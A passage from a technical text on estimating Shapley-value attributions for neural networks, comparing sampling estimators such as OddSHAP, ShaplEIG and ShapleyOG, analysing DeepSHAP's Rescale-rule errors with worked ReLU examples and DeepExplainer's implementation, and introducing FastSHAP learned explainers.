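which changes sign whenever a member of the group T enters or leaves the coalition. Replacing a coalition with its complement changes the membership of every feature in T, so the term is odd if T has an odd number of members and even otherwise. OddSHAP fits trees to the sampled coalitions, uses them to find the groups of odd size with the largest effects, and then runs a regression on those groups and the single features. It allows about one unknown for every ten coalitions. If there are fewer than ten coalitions per feature, it returns the Shapley values of the trees instead.

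Fumagalli and colleagues compared these methods on 30 predictions from each of eight models, two of which were neural networks. DistilBERT, a small language model, judged the sentiment of 14-token excerpts from film reviews. A vision transformer classified photographs divided into 16 patches. With so few features, the researchers could evaluate every coalition and compute the exact Shapley values. The table gives the mean squared errors in units of 10⁻⁵.

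| Estimator | DistilBERT, 1,440 coalitions | Vision transformer, 1,705 coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 75 | 12 |
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| PolySHAP, up to three features per term | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| Trees without correction | 36 | 4.6 |
| Regression MSR | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 |

Regression MSR had the lowest error on both networks. Its typical error, the square root of the value in the table, was about 0.006 per token and 0.003 per patch. On the text model, correcting for the trees' mistakes reduced the squared error by a factor of more than ten.

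OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight models, but much of its advantage came from the tree models. Compared with Leverage SHAP, it reduced the squared error by a factor of between 4 and nearly 700 on the six tree models, but by factors of only 1.7 and 2.7 on the two networks. With 10,000 coalitions, it cut the error at least sixfold on every model in that test, including both networks. But the text model's 14 tokens have only 16,384 possible coalitions, so sampling 10,000 of them (61%) saved little.

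### High-order interactions in networks

The different results for trees and networks seem to come from the *order* of their interactions, meaning the number of features in a joint effect. One method in the benchmark uses a fixed design of coalitions that treats every interaction of order five or higher as zero. It was the most accurate method on the tabular breast cancer data, but its errors on DistilBERT and the vision transformer were about 20 and 15 times those of Leverage SHAP.

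Fumagalli and colleagues then measured the interactions directly. They used 100,000 samples per model to recover the coefficients of the χ terms, and added up the squared coefficients at each order. Interactions of order five and higher were largely negligible in the tree models but remained substantial in both networks.

This finding helps to explain why PolySHAP did no better than Leverage SHAP on the networks. The size of the sample doesn't seem to be the reason. A polynomial with every group of up to three tokens has 469 unknowns, which left about three coalitions for each. A tree model of house prices with 15 features had about the same ratio, yet PolySHAP's error there was roughly a thousand times smaller than Leverage SHAP's. Terms up to order three were enough for the trees but evidently missed too much of the networks' behavior. PolySHAP would still reach the exact values if it evaluated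 every coalition, but with a limited sample, the interactions it leaves out act as noise, as they do in an additive fit.

It is less clear that the network architecture is responsible. The two networks classified text and images, with absent features taken from a single baseline, while the trees made predictions from tabular data, averaged over 50 background rows. A network trained on the same tables might have fewer high-order interactions. But text and image models are the networks people most often want to explain, and for them the result is a reason to be wary of any method that gains speed by ignoring high-order interactions.

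### Choosing each coalition in the light of the last

All the estimators so far draw coalitions by a rule set before the network produces any outputs, and they treat coalitions of the same size alike. This can waste evaluations. If an object fills three patches of a photograph, most of the uncertainty may concern how those patches interact, and varying them could improve the estimate more than switching patches of sky on and off.

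*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) chooses coalitions one at a time. Its surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts each coalition's value and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The model assumes that coalitions with similar members have similar values, and it learns from the data how much each feature matters to that similarity. For each candidate coalition, ShaplEIG calculates the *expected information gain*, which is how much evaluating that coalition should reduce the uncertainty about all the Shapley values together. It evaluates the candidate with the highest gain, refits the surrogate and repeats. Refitting makes the method adaptive because, if the surrogate's settings were fixed, the expected information gain would depend only on which coalitions had been evaluated and not on their values, so one could choose the whole sequence in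 advance.

Rundel and colleagues tested ShaplEIG with at most 512 evaluations on 15 problems, including a ResNet image classifier with 14 features and vision transformers with 9 and 16 patches. It matched or beat the established estimators on every problem, except over short ranges of the budget. The 16-patch transformer result is more informative than the 9-patch one, because 512 evaluations cover less than 1% of its coalitions. With 9 patches there are only 512 coalitions, so the full budget is enough to calculate the exact Shapley values.

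The drawback of ShaplEIG is the time it spends deciding what to evaluate. Refitting the surrogate took up to about two minutes per step with up to 16 features, and up to 25 minutes with about 100. A network that processes 500 images a second could get the exact answer for 16 patches and a single baseline by evaluating all 65,536 coalitions in a little over two minutes, about as long as one slow refit. ShaplEIG makes more sense when each evaluation involves retraining a model or paying for access to a very large one.

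Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) removed most of this overhead with *ShapleyOG*, which models only the odd part of the value function and selects coalitions in pairs. This halves the number of observations the Gaussian process handles, and they prove that, for given settings of the surrogate, it leaves the Shapley value estimates unchanged. ShapleyOG also refits the surrogate only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two, and makes quick updates in between. Excluding evaluation time, it was between 233 and 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG, and its error was on average 3% higher. On a problem with 101 features, the overhead for 2,048 evaluations fell from 18 hours to less than a minute.

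The next table gives ShapleyOG's average rank among seven estimators on the image and text models, where 1 is best. The other estimators included Leverage SHAP, Regression MSR and OddSHAP.

| Model | Features | 256 evaluations | 1,024 evaluations | 8,192 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review classifier | 14 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| ResNet18 | 14 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vision transformer | 16 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
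| DINOv2 (vision model) | 16 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

ShapleyOG was almost always the most accurate on ResNet18, but its lead was less consistent on the other three. Ranks don't measure how large the differences were. On average over 14 problems, most of them tabular, ShapleyOG reached OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations.

Whether that saves time depends on the network. Rundel and colleagues found that ShapleyOG beat the other estimators at equal total computing time when an evaluation took at least 0.1 seconds, but OddSHAP was faster at 0.01 seconds. An evaluation here means computing the value of one coalition, which may take many forward passes. With 100 background rows, a network that processes 1,000 rows a second takes 0.1 seconds per coalition, so ShapleyOG would be worth using. The digit network processes 10,000 rows a second and takes 0.01 seconds per coalition, so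 OddSHAP would be the better choice.

The comparison also assumes that every evaluation takes the same time. Graphics processors are most efficient when they run hundreds of inputs at once, which is easy if the whole sample is known in advance. ShapleyOG needs the results of one pair before it can select the next. With a single baseline, it therefore runs the network on only two inputs at a time, which could leave much of the hardware idle.

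### What better sampling leaves unsolved

These methods reduce the number of coalitions that need to be evaluated. On DistilBERT, Regression MSR had less than a twentieth of unbiased KernelSHAP's squared error when both used 1,440 evaluations. If KernelSHAP's variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of draws, as it usually does, it would need more than 30,000 draws to match that error, about twice the total number of coalitions.

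Still, 1,440 forward passes is a lot for an excerpt of 14 tokens. If a 500-token review needed the same number of coalitions per token, one explanation would take more than 50,000 passes against a single baseline, or 5 million against 100 background rows. It might need fewer, but the image and text models in these benchmarks had at most 16 features, so nobody has shown how the errors grow on longer inputs. This is hard to test because exact values for 500 tokens are infeasible to compute. All of these estimators also start again with each new input, unlike explainers trained in advance.

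Better sampling also does not correct a badly chosen value function. The benchmarks measure only how close an estimate comes to the exact Shapley values for a given method of filling in absent words or patches, so a low error is not evidence that the method is good.

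## DeepSHAP: passing attributions back through the network

Sampling methods use only a network's outputs to explain it. But people explaining a network usually have its weights and know what each layer computes. Most of these computations are weighted sums or functions of a single number, so attributions for them are easy to compute. DeepSHAP computes these attributions and combines them from the output back to the input, much as backpropagation combines gradients.

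The main reason to pass attributions back through the network is speed. DeepSHAP compares the explicand with one background row at a time. For each pair, it runs both rows forward through the network and then back, however many features there are. For the digit image and 100 background rows, that takes 200 forward passes and 200 backward passes. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, the total equals 600 forward passes, or 0.06 seconds on hardware that processes 10,000 digit images a second. KernelSHAP with 50,000 coalitions would take more than eight minutes. DeepSHAP needs the same number of passes for a colour photograph with 150,528 input values, for which KernelSHAP's regression is impractical.

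DeepSHAP needs a separate backward pass for each output, whereas KernelSHAP can explain all ten digit classes from the same evaluations. DeepSHAP would still take less than a second for all ten. It also doesn't sample coalitions at random, so with a fixed background set its attributions are the same on every run.

However, the attributions are approximate, and extra computation doesn't make them converge to the exact Shapley values.

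### DeepLIFT's multipliers

DeepSHAP is built on DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje. DeepLIFT explains an output by comparing it with the output for a reference input, which plays the same role as a baseline. Every unit in the network has one value for the explicand and another for the baseline, and Δ stands for the difference between them. DeepLIFT gives each input a contribution C to the change in the output o, and requires the contributions to add up:

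$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta o} = \Delta o.$$

DeepLIFT's name for this is *summation-to-delta*. It is the additivity property for a single baseline.

To get the contributions, DeepLIFT computes a *multiplier* for each step, which is the contribution divided by the change in the input, C/Δx. A multiplier resembles a gradient, but it measures the slope over the whole distance from the baseline to the explicand instead of at one point. Multipliers combine by a chain rule. If input i affects the output through several hidden units h₁, h₂ and so on, then

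$$m_{x_i o} = \sum_j m_{x_i h_j}\, m_{h_j o}.$$

For a weighted sum, the multiplier is simply the weight. For an activation function g, which turns a unit's total input h into its output, DeepLIFT's *Rescale rule* uses the ratio of the two changes:

$$m_{h g} = \frac{g(h^{e})-g(h^{b})}{h^{e}-h^{b}},$$

where e marks the explicand and b the baseline. After the backward pass, each feature's attribution is its overall multiplier times the change in the feature.

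A single unit, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows how the Rescale rule works. The activation function ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (2, 1), the unit's total input rises from −1 to 2 and its output rises from 0 to 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 2/3. The first feature changed by 2, so its attribution is 4/3, and the second changed by 1, so its attribution is 2/3.

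These add up to 2, the change in the output. Attributions from ordinary gradients would not. The slope at the baseline is 0, which gives both features 0, and the slope at the explicand is 1, which gives them 2 and 1, a total of 3.

### Shapley values for each component

DeepLIFT's rules were intuitive, but its developers had chosen them heuristically. Lundberg and Lee found a more principled reading in 2017. Exact Shapley values are out of reach for a whole network but easy to compute for many of its parts. In a weighted sum, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its change. An activation function has only one input, so that input gets the whole change in the output. Dividing either value by the change in the input gives DeepLIFT's multiplier. Deep SHAP, as they called the method, therefore defines the multiplier of any component f as

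$$m_{x_i f}=\frac{\phi_i(f,x)}{x_i-E[x_i]},$$

and passes these multipliers backwards by the same chain rule.

For sums and activation functions, this gives the same numbers as the Rescale rule. The results can differ for a component with several inputs, such as a max pooling unit, which outputs the largest value in a small patch. The quiz puzzle also takes a maximum, and a rule that credits only the largest input gives the first man all 5 dollars, but his Shapley value is 3. Lundberg and Lee showed how to compute the Shapley values for a maximum of M inputs in about M² steps, without evaluating every coalition.

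The Shapley values of the parts are exact, but chaining them is an approximation unless the network is linear. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, a product of three features, chaining exact values gives the features shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 each.

### How one ReLU unit causes an error

The same thing happens with a single ReLU, because the Rescale rule treats the weighted sum and the activation function as separate steps. With only two features, we can compare its answer with the exact one. In the example above, the first feature alone raises the total input to 1, so the output is 1. The second feature alone raises it to 0, so the output is still 0. With both, the output is 2. Averaging over the two orderings gives

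$$\phi_1=\frac{1+2}{2}=\frac32,\qquad \phi_2=\frac{0+1}{2}=\frac12.$$

The Rescale rule gave 4/3 and 2/3, so it undervalues the first feature and overvalues the second by 1/6 each. It divides the output in proportion to how much each feature changes the total input, which is two to one. But the first unit of that change only brings the total up to zero, which doesn't raise the output, and only the first feature can push the total above zero on its own.

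Both answers sum to 2, so checking the sum can't detect the error. Averaging over more background rows wouldn't remove it. If the background set contained a thousand copies of (0, 0), the average attributions would still be 4/3 and 2/3.

The Rescale rule is exact here if the unit stays on the same side of its threshold for every coalition. With a baseline of (1, 1), for instance, the total input is positive with or without each feature, so the unit behaves like a linear function. In a deep network, though, thousands of units may cross their thresholds, and the chain rule carries the resulting errors back to the input, where some may cancel and others may add up.

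Because the calculation follows the layers, the attributions also depend on how the network is built. Exact Shapley values depend only on the function a network computes, so two networks that always give the same outputs get the same attributions. This property is called *implementation invariance*. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) acknowledge in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that DeepSHAP doesn't guarantee it.

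For example, these two networks agree whenever x₂ is zero or positive:

- Network A: ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1)
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂)

With a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (4, 1), both outputs rise from 0 to 2.

| Attributions | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale rule, network A | 2.67 | −0.67 |
| Rescale rule, network B | 3 | −1 |
| Exact Shapley values, either network | 2.5 | −0.5 |

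An extra ReLU triples the error for both features without changing any of the outputs. DeepSHAP attributions can therefore differ between two architectures even where the models give identical outputs.

### One average baseline or many baselines

The 2017 version of DeepSHAP used a single baseline, the average input E[x]. This is safe only if the model is linear, an assumption that also appears in Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values. In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019), Chen, Lundberg and Lee describe the single baseline as a problem in the original formulation and correct it by computing attributions against each background row separately and then averaging them.

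The correction follows because marginal Shapley values are averages of single-baseline Shapley values. We can see its effect on the same ReLU unit, with background rows (0, 0) and (2, 2) and the explicand (2, 1).

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 version, average row (1, 1) as baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Later version, average over both rows | 0.67 | −0.17 | 0.5 |
| Exact marginal Shapley values | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

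The average output over the two rows is 1.5, but the output at the average row is 1. The 2017 version therefore attributes the difference from 1 instead of the difference from 1.5, and it assigns zero to the second feature because that feature's value equals the average. The later version's attributions have the correct sum and are closer to the exact Shapley values for both features. They aren't exact because the proof covers averages of exact Shapley values, and DeepSHAP averages approximations.

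Both papers also compared baselines on a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 75.56% accuracy. They explained three pictures of dark objects, a plane, a horse and an ostrich. One set of attributions used an all-black baseline, as DeepLIFT often does, and the other used 1,000 random training images. The researchers sorted the pixels into ten brightness bands and added up the absolute attributions in each. The black baseline gave the dark pixels little attribution, although they made up much of each picture, including the object. The random images gave them much more.

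This follows from the formula, because a pixel that matches the baseline always gets zero attribution. Chen and colleagues found the same bias in two other methods, IME and Integrated Gradients, when they used a black baseline. Three pictures are enough to illustrate a mathematical fact. But the experiment doesn't compare the averaged attributions with the 2017 version, whose baseline would have been a grey average image instead of a black one, so the case against that version rests on the mathematics.

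The attributions also depend on which rows are in the background set. Chen and colleagues used a network that predicted death within fifteen years from health-survey data, and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When the background set was 1,000 random people, his age and sex dominated the explanation. When it was 1,000 men over 60, sex no longer contributed, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more, because older men are less active than the general population. Both explanations are legitimate, but a doctor would probably find the second more useful.

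The paper suggests finding such groups automatically by clustering the training data on features that a person can't change, such as age and sex. In a test on older men, the researchers replaced the features ranked most important with their average values among older men and measured how much the predictions changed. Attributions computed against the matching cluster did much better than those computed against the general population, which is to be expected because the test also compares the men with other older men. The result confirms that the choice of background changes what the attributions measure.

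SHAP's documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000 random rows and warns that using the whole training set would take an unreasonable amount of computation. It describes the estimate of the expected output as good with 100 rows and very good with 1,000, and attributes this to the variance falling as 1/√N, which is strictly the rate for the standard error. For the digit image, 1,000 rows would still take only 0.6 seconds.

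The documentation reports no experiment on how the attributions themselves vary with the number of rows, which must depend on the model and the data. A user can check whether 100 rows are enough by computing attributions with two separate sets of 100 and comparing them. If the order of the main features changes, the set is too small. This only tests the effect of the choice of rows, because the Rescale rule's errors affect both results.

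### Splitting a unit's inputs

The Rescale rule is least accurate when features push a unit in opposite directions. Take y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (1, 1). The unit's total input is zero in both cases, so the rule has no change to pass back and gives both features zero. But changing x₁ alone raises the output to 1, and then changing x₂ brings it back to 0. The exact Shapley values are 1/2 for x₁ and −1/2 for x₂.

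DeepLIFT has a second rule, *RevealCancel*, for this problem. It separates the features that raise a unit's total input from those that lower it, and treats the two groups as players in a two-player game. If the groups change the total by Δ⁺ and Δ⁻, the share of the positive group is its average effect over the two orderings:

$$\phi_+=\tfrac12\big[g(h^b+\Delta^+)-g(h^b)\big]+\tfrac12\big[g(h^b+\Delta^++\Delta^-)-g(h^b+\Delta^-)\big].$$

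Exchanging the signs gives the negative group's share. RevealCancel then divides each group's share among its members in proportion to how much they changed the total. In this example each group has one member, so RevealCancel gives the exact answer, 1/2 and −1/2.

It doesn't help with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), because both features push the unit in the same direction. They therefore form one group, whose share is split between them proportionally, again giving 4/3 and 2/3.

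Chen and colleagues describe both rules as cases of a more general approximation. It splits a unit's inputs into k groups, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's value proportionally among its inputs. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. More groups should bring the result closer to the exact values for that unit, but each unit then has 2ᵏ combinations of groups to evaluate. With one group per input, a unit connected to all 784 pixels would again require evaluating 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations.

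Choosing the two groups differently is an improvement that takes less computation. The 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues introduced a variant called RevealCancel-Mean, which, judging by its name, splits the inputs at their mean contribution instead of at zero. In the ReLU example, the two features contribute 2 and 1, so splitting at their mean of 1.5 puts them in separate groups and gives the exact values of 3/2 and 1/2. Chen and colleagues tested the variant on ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), with a baseline of zeros and 100 explicands whose values ranged from −1,000 to 1,000. Four features have only 16 coalitions, so they could compute the exact values. The average error was much smaller than with the Rescale rule and somewhat smaller than with the original RevealCancel. Because the test used a single unit, it doesn't show how much the rule would help in a network with many layers.

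DASP, which Ancona, Öztireli and Gross proposed in 2019, replaces each unit's single value with a probability distribution. The ReLU example shows why that might help. When we add the first feature, the second is already present in half of the orderings, so the total input before the addition is equally likely to be −1 or 0. Adding 2 raises the output by 1 in the first case and by 2 in the second. The average is 3/2, which is the exact Shapley value. The Rescale rule misses this value because it uses only the two endpoints.

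DASP uses distributions at every layer. According to Chen and colleagues, it aims to estimate the same SHAP values as DeepSHAP but needs many more model evaluations. They also note that DeepSHAP could use DASP for the parts of a model where the simpler rule is too inaccurate.

### How accurate the attributions are

The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues found bias in fast methods for deep networks. This bias is harder to notice than KernelSHAP's sampling error because DeepSHAP returns the same attributions every time, so its error doesn't show up as disagreement between runs. That consistency could easily make DeepSHAP look more reliable than it is.

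The size of the bias in real networks is less clear, because most experiments measure something else. Lundberg and Lee compared two versions of DeepLIFT with KernelSHAP and LIME on a digit classifier with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They used each method to choose 20% of the pixels to erase to turn an 8 into a 3, and measured the change in the network's log odds over 20 images. The newer version of DeepLIFT, which its developers had changed to match Shapley values more closely, did better than the old one, and Lundberg and Lee took the results as support for estimates closer to SHAP values. But DeepLIFT explained a normalised version of the last linear layer, while KernelSHAP explained the model's final output. The test also came before DeepSHAP averaged over a background set.

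In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a convolutional network to extract features from digit images and passed those features to an ensemble of boosted trees that recognised zeros. They compared G-DeepSHAP, an extension of DeepSHAP to chains of different models, with KernelSHAP, LIME and IME, each of which used 100,000 samples. For each method, they erased the 10% of pixels with the largest positive or negative attributions. Erasing the pixels selected with G-DeepSHAP changed the prediction more effectively than erasing those selected with KernelSHAP or LIME, and about as effectively as erasing those selected with IME. G-DeepSHAP was also about ten times as fast as the sampling methods. This speedup is much smaller than the number of forward passes would suggest, though G-DeepSHAP had to explain the trees as well.

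Sampling noise could explain why DeepSHAP, an approximate method, beat KernelSHAP, which converges to the exact values. In a similar test on simulated data in 2019, Chen and colleagues also found DeepSHAP slightly ahead, and suspected that noise had held back KernelSHAP and IME. Another cause they suggest for the digits is that the software's default settings penalise KernelSHAP's regression, which may explain why its attributions resembled DeepSHAP's for some images and not others. Erasing pixels tests whether a method finds the influential ones, which it can do well while getting their exact shares wrong.

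Chen and colleagues cite two further studies of neural networks alone. Schwab and Karlen found that DeepSHAP was fast and performed well in erasure tests on digits and CIFAR images. Sixt and colleagues found that many methods that modify the backward pass produce attributions that don't depend on the parameters of the later layers. Such attributions can't explain a particular prediction very well, since scrambling the layers that determine the prediction would hardly change them. The exception was DeepLIFT, whose Rescale rule DeepSHAP also uses.

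Researchers have also used DeepSHAP where too many features make sampling impractical. Chen and colleagues explained two networks that predicted Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer stage from gene activity, and added up the attributions of genes in the same biological pathway. Several of the top genes and pathways had known links to the diseases. This suggests that the networks had learned something real, but it's only weak evidence that the attributions are accurate, because many genes have some published link to cancer. As with grouped pixels, the sum of a pathway's gene attributions generally differs from the Shapley value of the pathway treated as a single feature.

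A more direct test for a small network, such as one with ten features, is to compute the exact marginal Shapley values and compare them with DeepSHAP's attributions feature by feature. For larger networks, one can run KernelSHAP to convergence on a handful of predictions, using the same background rows and model output. If the two methods agree closely on those, it is more reasonable to use DeepSHAP for the remaining thousands. Chen and colleagues recommend DeepSHAP mainly for debugging and for finding patterns that deserve further study. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running a method with stronger guarantees to completion or using an interpretable model.

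### Which layers DeepExplainer supports

Most people use DeepSHAP through DeepExplainer, a class in the SHAP library. The library's README for release 0.54.1, from October 2026, calls the method "only approximate" and describes its support for PyTorch, one of the two main deep-learning frameworks, as "preliminary".

DeepExplainer needs a rule for each operation between the input and the output. In SHAP's *deep_tf.py*, an older version of the TensorFlow code, these rules replace TensorFlow's gradients during the backward pass. The code puts the background rows and copies of the explicand in one batch, so each rule can compare a unit's value for the explicand with its value for a background row.

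| Operation | What the code passes back |
|---|---|
| Convolution, addition, average pooling, batch normalisation | The ordinary gradient, since these are linear |
| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, exponential and similar functions | The Rescale multiplier |
| A product, quotient or maximum of two changing inputs | Shapley values for two players |
| Softmax | The rules for its parts: exponential, sum and division |
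| Max pooling | Credit for the largest values in the explicand and the baseline |

The code doesn't include RevealCancel, so this version of DeepExplainer has the full error of the Rescale rule. If a unit's input changes by less than a millionth, the code uses the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by zero.

The max pooling rule is simpler than the one Lundberg and Lee derived. On the quiz puzzle, with a baseline of zeros, it gives all 5 dollars to the first man instead of splitting them 3, 2 and 0. But SHAP's README lists max among the components that the library handles with Shapley equations. Anyone explaining a network with max pooling can check how their own release behaves by running a small example like this one.

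TensorFlow's execution mode determines what happens to an operation without a rule. In the older graph mode, the code leaves the operation's ordinary gradient in place without a warning. In eager mode, which runs each operation immediately, the code looks up every operation under a special name that it creates only for those in its table. An unlisted operation should therefore stop the calculation with an error, which is inconvenient but better than getting wrong attributions without a warning.

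More rules have been added over time. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list rules for the activation function SELU in TensorFlow and PyTorch, added in 2024, and for PyTorch's Identity and Flatten layers, added in 2025. An ordinary gradient is correct for Identity and Flatten, because they pass their values on unchanged, but would give wrong multipliers for SELU, which is nonlinear. A network that fails or gives strange results in one release may therefore work in the next.

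To catch missing rules, DeepExplainer checks that the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the average background output. If ReLU had no rule, for instance, the graph-mode code would use its slope at the baseline. In the example with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (2, 1), that slope is zero, so both features would get 0. The sum would be 2 short and the check would fail. The error message gives two possible causes, rounding and an operation that the library doesn't fully support.

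This check is on by default, but the PyTorch version has had it only since release 0.43.0 in October 2023, according to SHAP's *Releases*, so older PyTorch results may contain unnoticed errors of this kind. In the TensorFlow code, the check fails if any sum is off by 0.01 or more, whatever the scale of the output. Harmless rounding could therefore fail the check when a model predicts house prices in dollars, while attributions for a disease risk of 0.5% could be off by more than the prediction itself and still pass. Users can switch the check off, but the attributions will still be wrong if an operation has no rule.

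DeepSHAP can also fail on a PyTorch network because of how the network is coded. PyTorch implementations of the Rescale rule typically attach functions called hooks to each module to record its input and output during the forward pass. Suppose a network defines one ReLU module and uses it after two different layers. If the hook keeps only one record per module, the second use overwrites the record of the first, and the backward pass applies the wrong multiplier to one of the layers.

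*In-place* modules, which save memory by overwriting their input with their output, cause a similar problem. In the ReLU example, the recorded input would go from 0 to 2 instead of from −1 to 2, so the multiplier would be 1 instead of 2/3. The features would get 2 and 1, which sum to 3 instead of 2, so the additivity check would fail. The usual remedy is to define a separate module for each use and turn off the in-place option, neither of which changes the network's predictions.

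The network must also be in prediction mode. In training mode, dropout switches off random units, so the explicand and the baseline would effectively pass through different networks. DeepExplainer's TensorFlow version looks for the setting that controls training mode and turns it off. It also requires the output to be a single number or a flat list of numbers, so the user must choose one output or combine several before explaining a model that labels every pixel of an image.

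A second implementation can help find software errors. Captum, an explanation library from Meta, has its own DeepLIFT code for PyTorch, and one can run both libraries on the same explicand and baseline. If they disagree, at least one of them is probably mishandling a layer. But if both use the Rescale rule, they will give the same wrong attributions, 4/3 and 2/3, for the ReLU example.

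## Learned explainers and networks built for exact values

KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP take a finished network and compute each explanation from scratch. Other methods do most of the work beforehand. One trains a separate network, called an *amortised explainer*, to output the original network's attributions in a single forward pass. Training can take hours, but each explanation then takes milliseconds. Another designs the original network so that its Shapley values are easy to compute. The values can then be exact, but the design limits what the network can learn.

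### Training one network to explain another

The obvious way to train an explainer is to compute the Shapley values for thousands of inputs and teach a network to imitate them. However, as Covert, Kim and colleagues point out in *Stochastic Amortization*, computing exact values for training is often infeasible. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to do without them. FastSHAP trains the explainer on the same regression that KernelSHAP solves, but over many inputs at once. If φ(x, y; θ) is the explainer's output for input x and class y, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

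$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y}\,\mathbb E_{S}\Big[\big(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\varnothing)-\textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\big)^2\Big],$$

where the coalitions S come from the Shapley kernel. Each step takes an input and a random coalition, computes the coalition's value, and compares it with the sum of the explainer's attributions for the features in the coalition. It then adjusts θ to bring the two closer.

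The sickness score shows why this leads to Shapley values. For a patient with both symptoms, the squared error on the fever coalition is smallest when fever's attribution is 5, and the same is true of cough's attribution on the cough coalition. But the two attributions must add up to 2, so the total squared error is smallest when each is 1, which is the exact Shapley value. KernelSHAP would need to evaluate both coalitions for every patient. FastSHAP can train on one coalition for one patient and the other for a similar patient, because the same network explains both patients.

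FastSHAP can correct the sum of its attributions by dividing any shortfall equally among the features. Jethani and colleagues prove that this brings the estimates closer to the exact values. All attributions with the correct sum, including the exact values, lie on a plane, and the correction moves the estimate to the nearest point on that plane.

The explainer with the lowest possible loss provably outputs exact Shapley values if it has enough training data and is flexible enough to represent them. Neither condition is easy to verify. Unlike KernelSHAP, a trained explainer can't improve its answer with more computation on the same input.

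Training still requires a value for every sampled coalition. By default, FastSHAP gets it from a *surrogate*, a separate model trained to reproduce the original model's outputs when some features are masked. The surrogates in the sampling methods instead model the coalitions of a single input. A perfect surrogate would return the conditional expectation, so FastSHAP's default is the conditional value function. Each coalition then takes one model evaluation instead of one per background row, but conditional values can also credit features that the model ignores. To avoid this, users can train FastSHAP with the marginal or baseline value function. Jethani and colleagues found similar savings with all three on bank-marketing data.

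### Accuracy and the number of explanations needed

On three tabular datasets with 12, 60 and 96 features, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per explanation to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass. The best sampling method, which pairs each random ordering of the features with its reverse, needed 200 to 500. With more evaluations than that, sampling gives more accurate attributions than FastSHAP.

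For images, the researchers used ResNet-50 classifiers and divided each picture into 196 patches. Computing exact values for 196 features is infeasible, so they tested the rankings indirectly. In the exclusion test, they removed patches in order of importance and measured how often a separate model's prediction still matched the original classifier's. In the inclusion test, they added patches in the same order. The table gives the area under each test's curve, which should be low for exclusion and high for inclusion.

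| Method | Exclusion, CIFAR-10 | Exclusion, Imagenette | Inclusion, CIFAR-10 | Inclusion, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP with the surrogate | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP with zeros | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

FastSHAP and KernelSHAP with the surrogate estimate the same Shapley values, yet FastSHAP does clearly better on the exclusion test and KernelSHAP with the surrogate does better on the inclusion test. We therefore can't use these tests to determine which is closer to the exact values. The tests may also favour both methods over the rest, because the model used to evaluate the altered images was trained on masked images in much the same way as the surrogate.

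The difference in speed is much clearer. FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, whereas DeepSHAP took 5 to 6 minutes and KernelSHAP took 7.5 to 18 hours. But FastSHAP first needed 2.4 hours of training on Imagenette and 11.6 hours on CIFAR-10. Including training, it takes less total time than KernelSHAP after about 130 images on Imagenette and 1,500 on CIFAR-10. It takes less than DeepSHAP only after about 25,000 and 130,000 images, more than either dataset contains. For someone who only wants to explain a few hundred predictions, training an explainer makes sense if the alternative is KernelSHAP, but not if DeepSHAP is accurate enough.

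### Vision transformers and unfamiliar images

Patches are easier to leave out of a vision transformer than out of a ResNet. Vision transformers typically cut a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches and combine them through attention, which lets each patch draw on information from the others. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2023) hide patches with attention masking, then train an explainer as in FastSHAP. They report more accurate explanations than existing methods for these networks, including attention rollout (which relies on attention weights), GradCAM (gradients) and LRP (backward passes).

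An image split into 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ coalitions, so researchers again have to check accuracy on whole images with indirect tests or long sampling runs. The training times for ResNet-50, which used the same number of patches, are a rough guide to the computation needed, though many vision transformers are larger and would take longer.

A learned explainer can also fail on inputs unlike its training data. The proof that FastSHAP's best explainer is exact covers only inputs from the training distribution. If an explainer has learned from daylight photographs, its training loss doesn't determine its output for an infrared image, even when the classifier still works. Adding up the attributions won't reveal the problem, because FastSHAP's correction makes them sum to the correct total for any input.

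A better check is to draw some random coalitions for the suspicious image, compute their values, and compare them with the sums of the explainer's attributions. Even exact Shapley values won't fit perfectly if the features interact, so one should compare the fit with that on ordinary images. If the fit is much worse for the suspicious image, running KernelSHAP on that image is safer.

### Faster training and changing inputs

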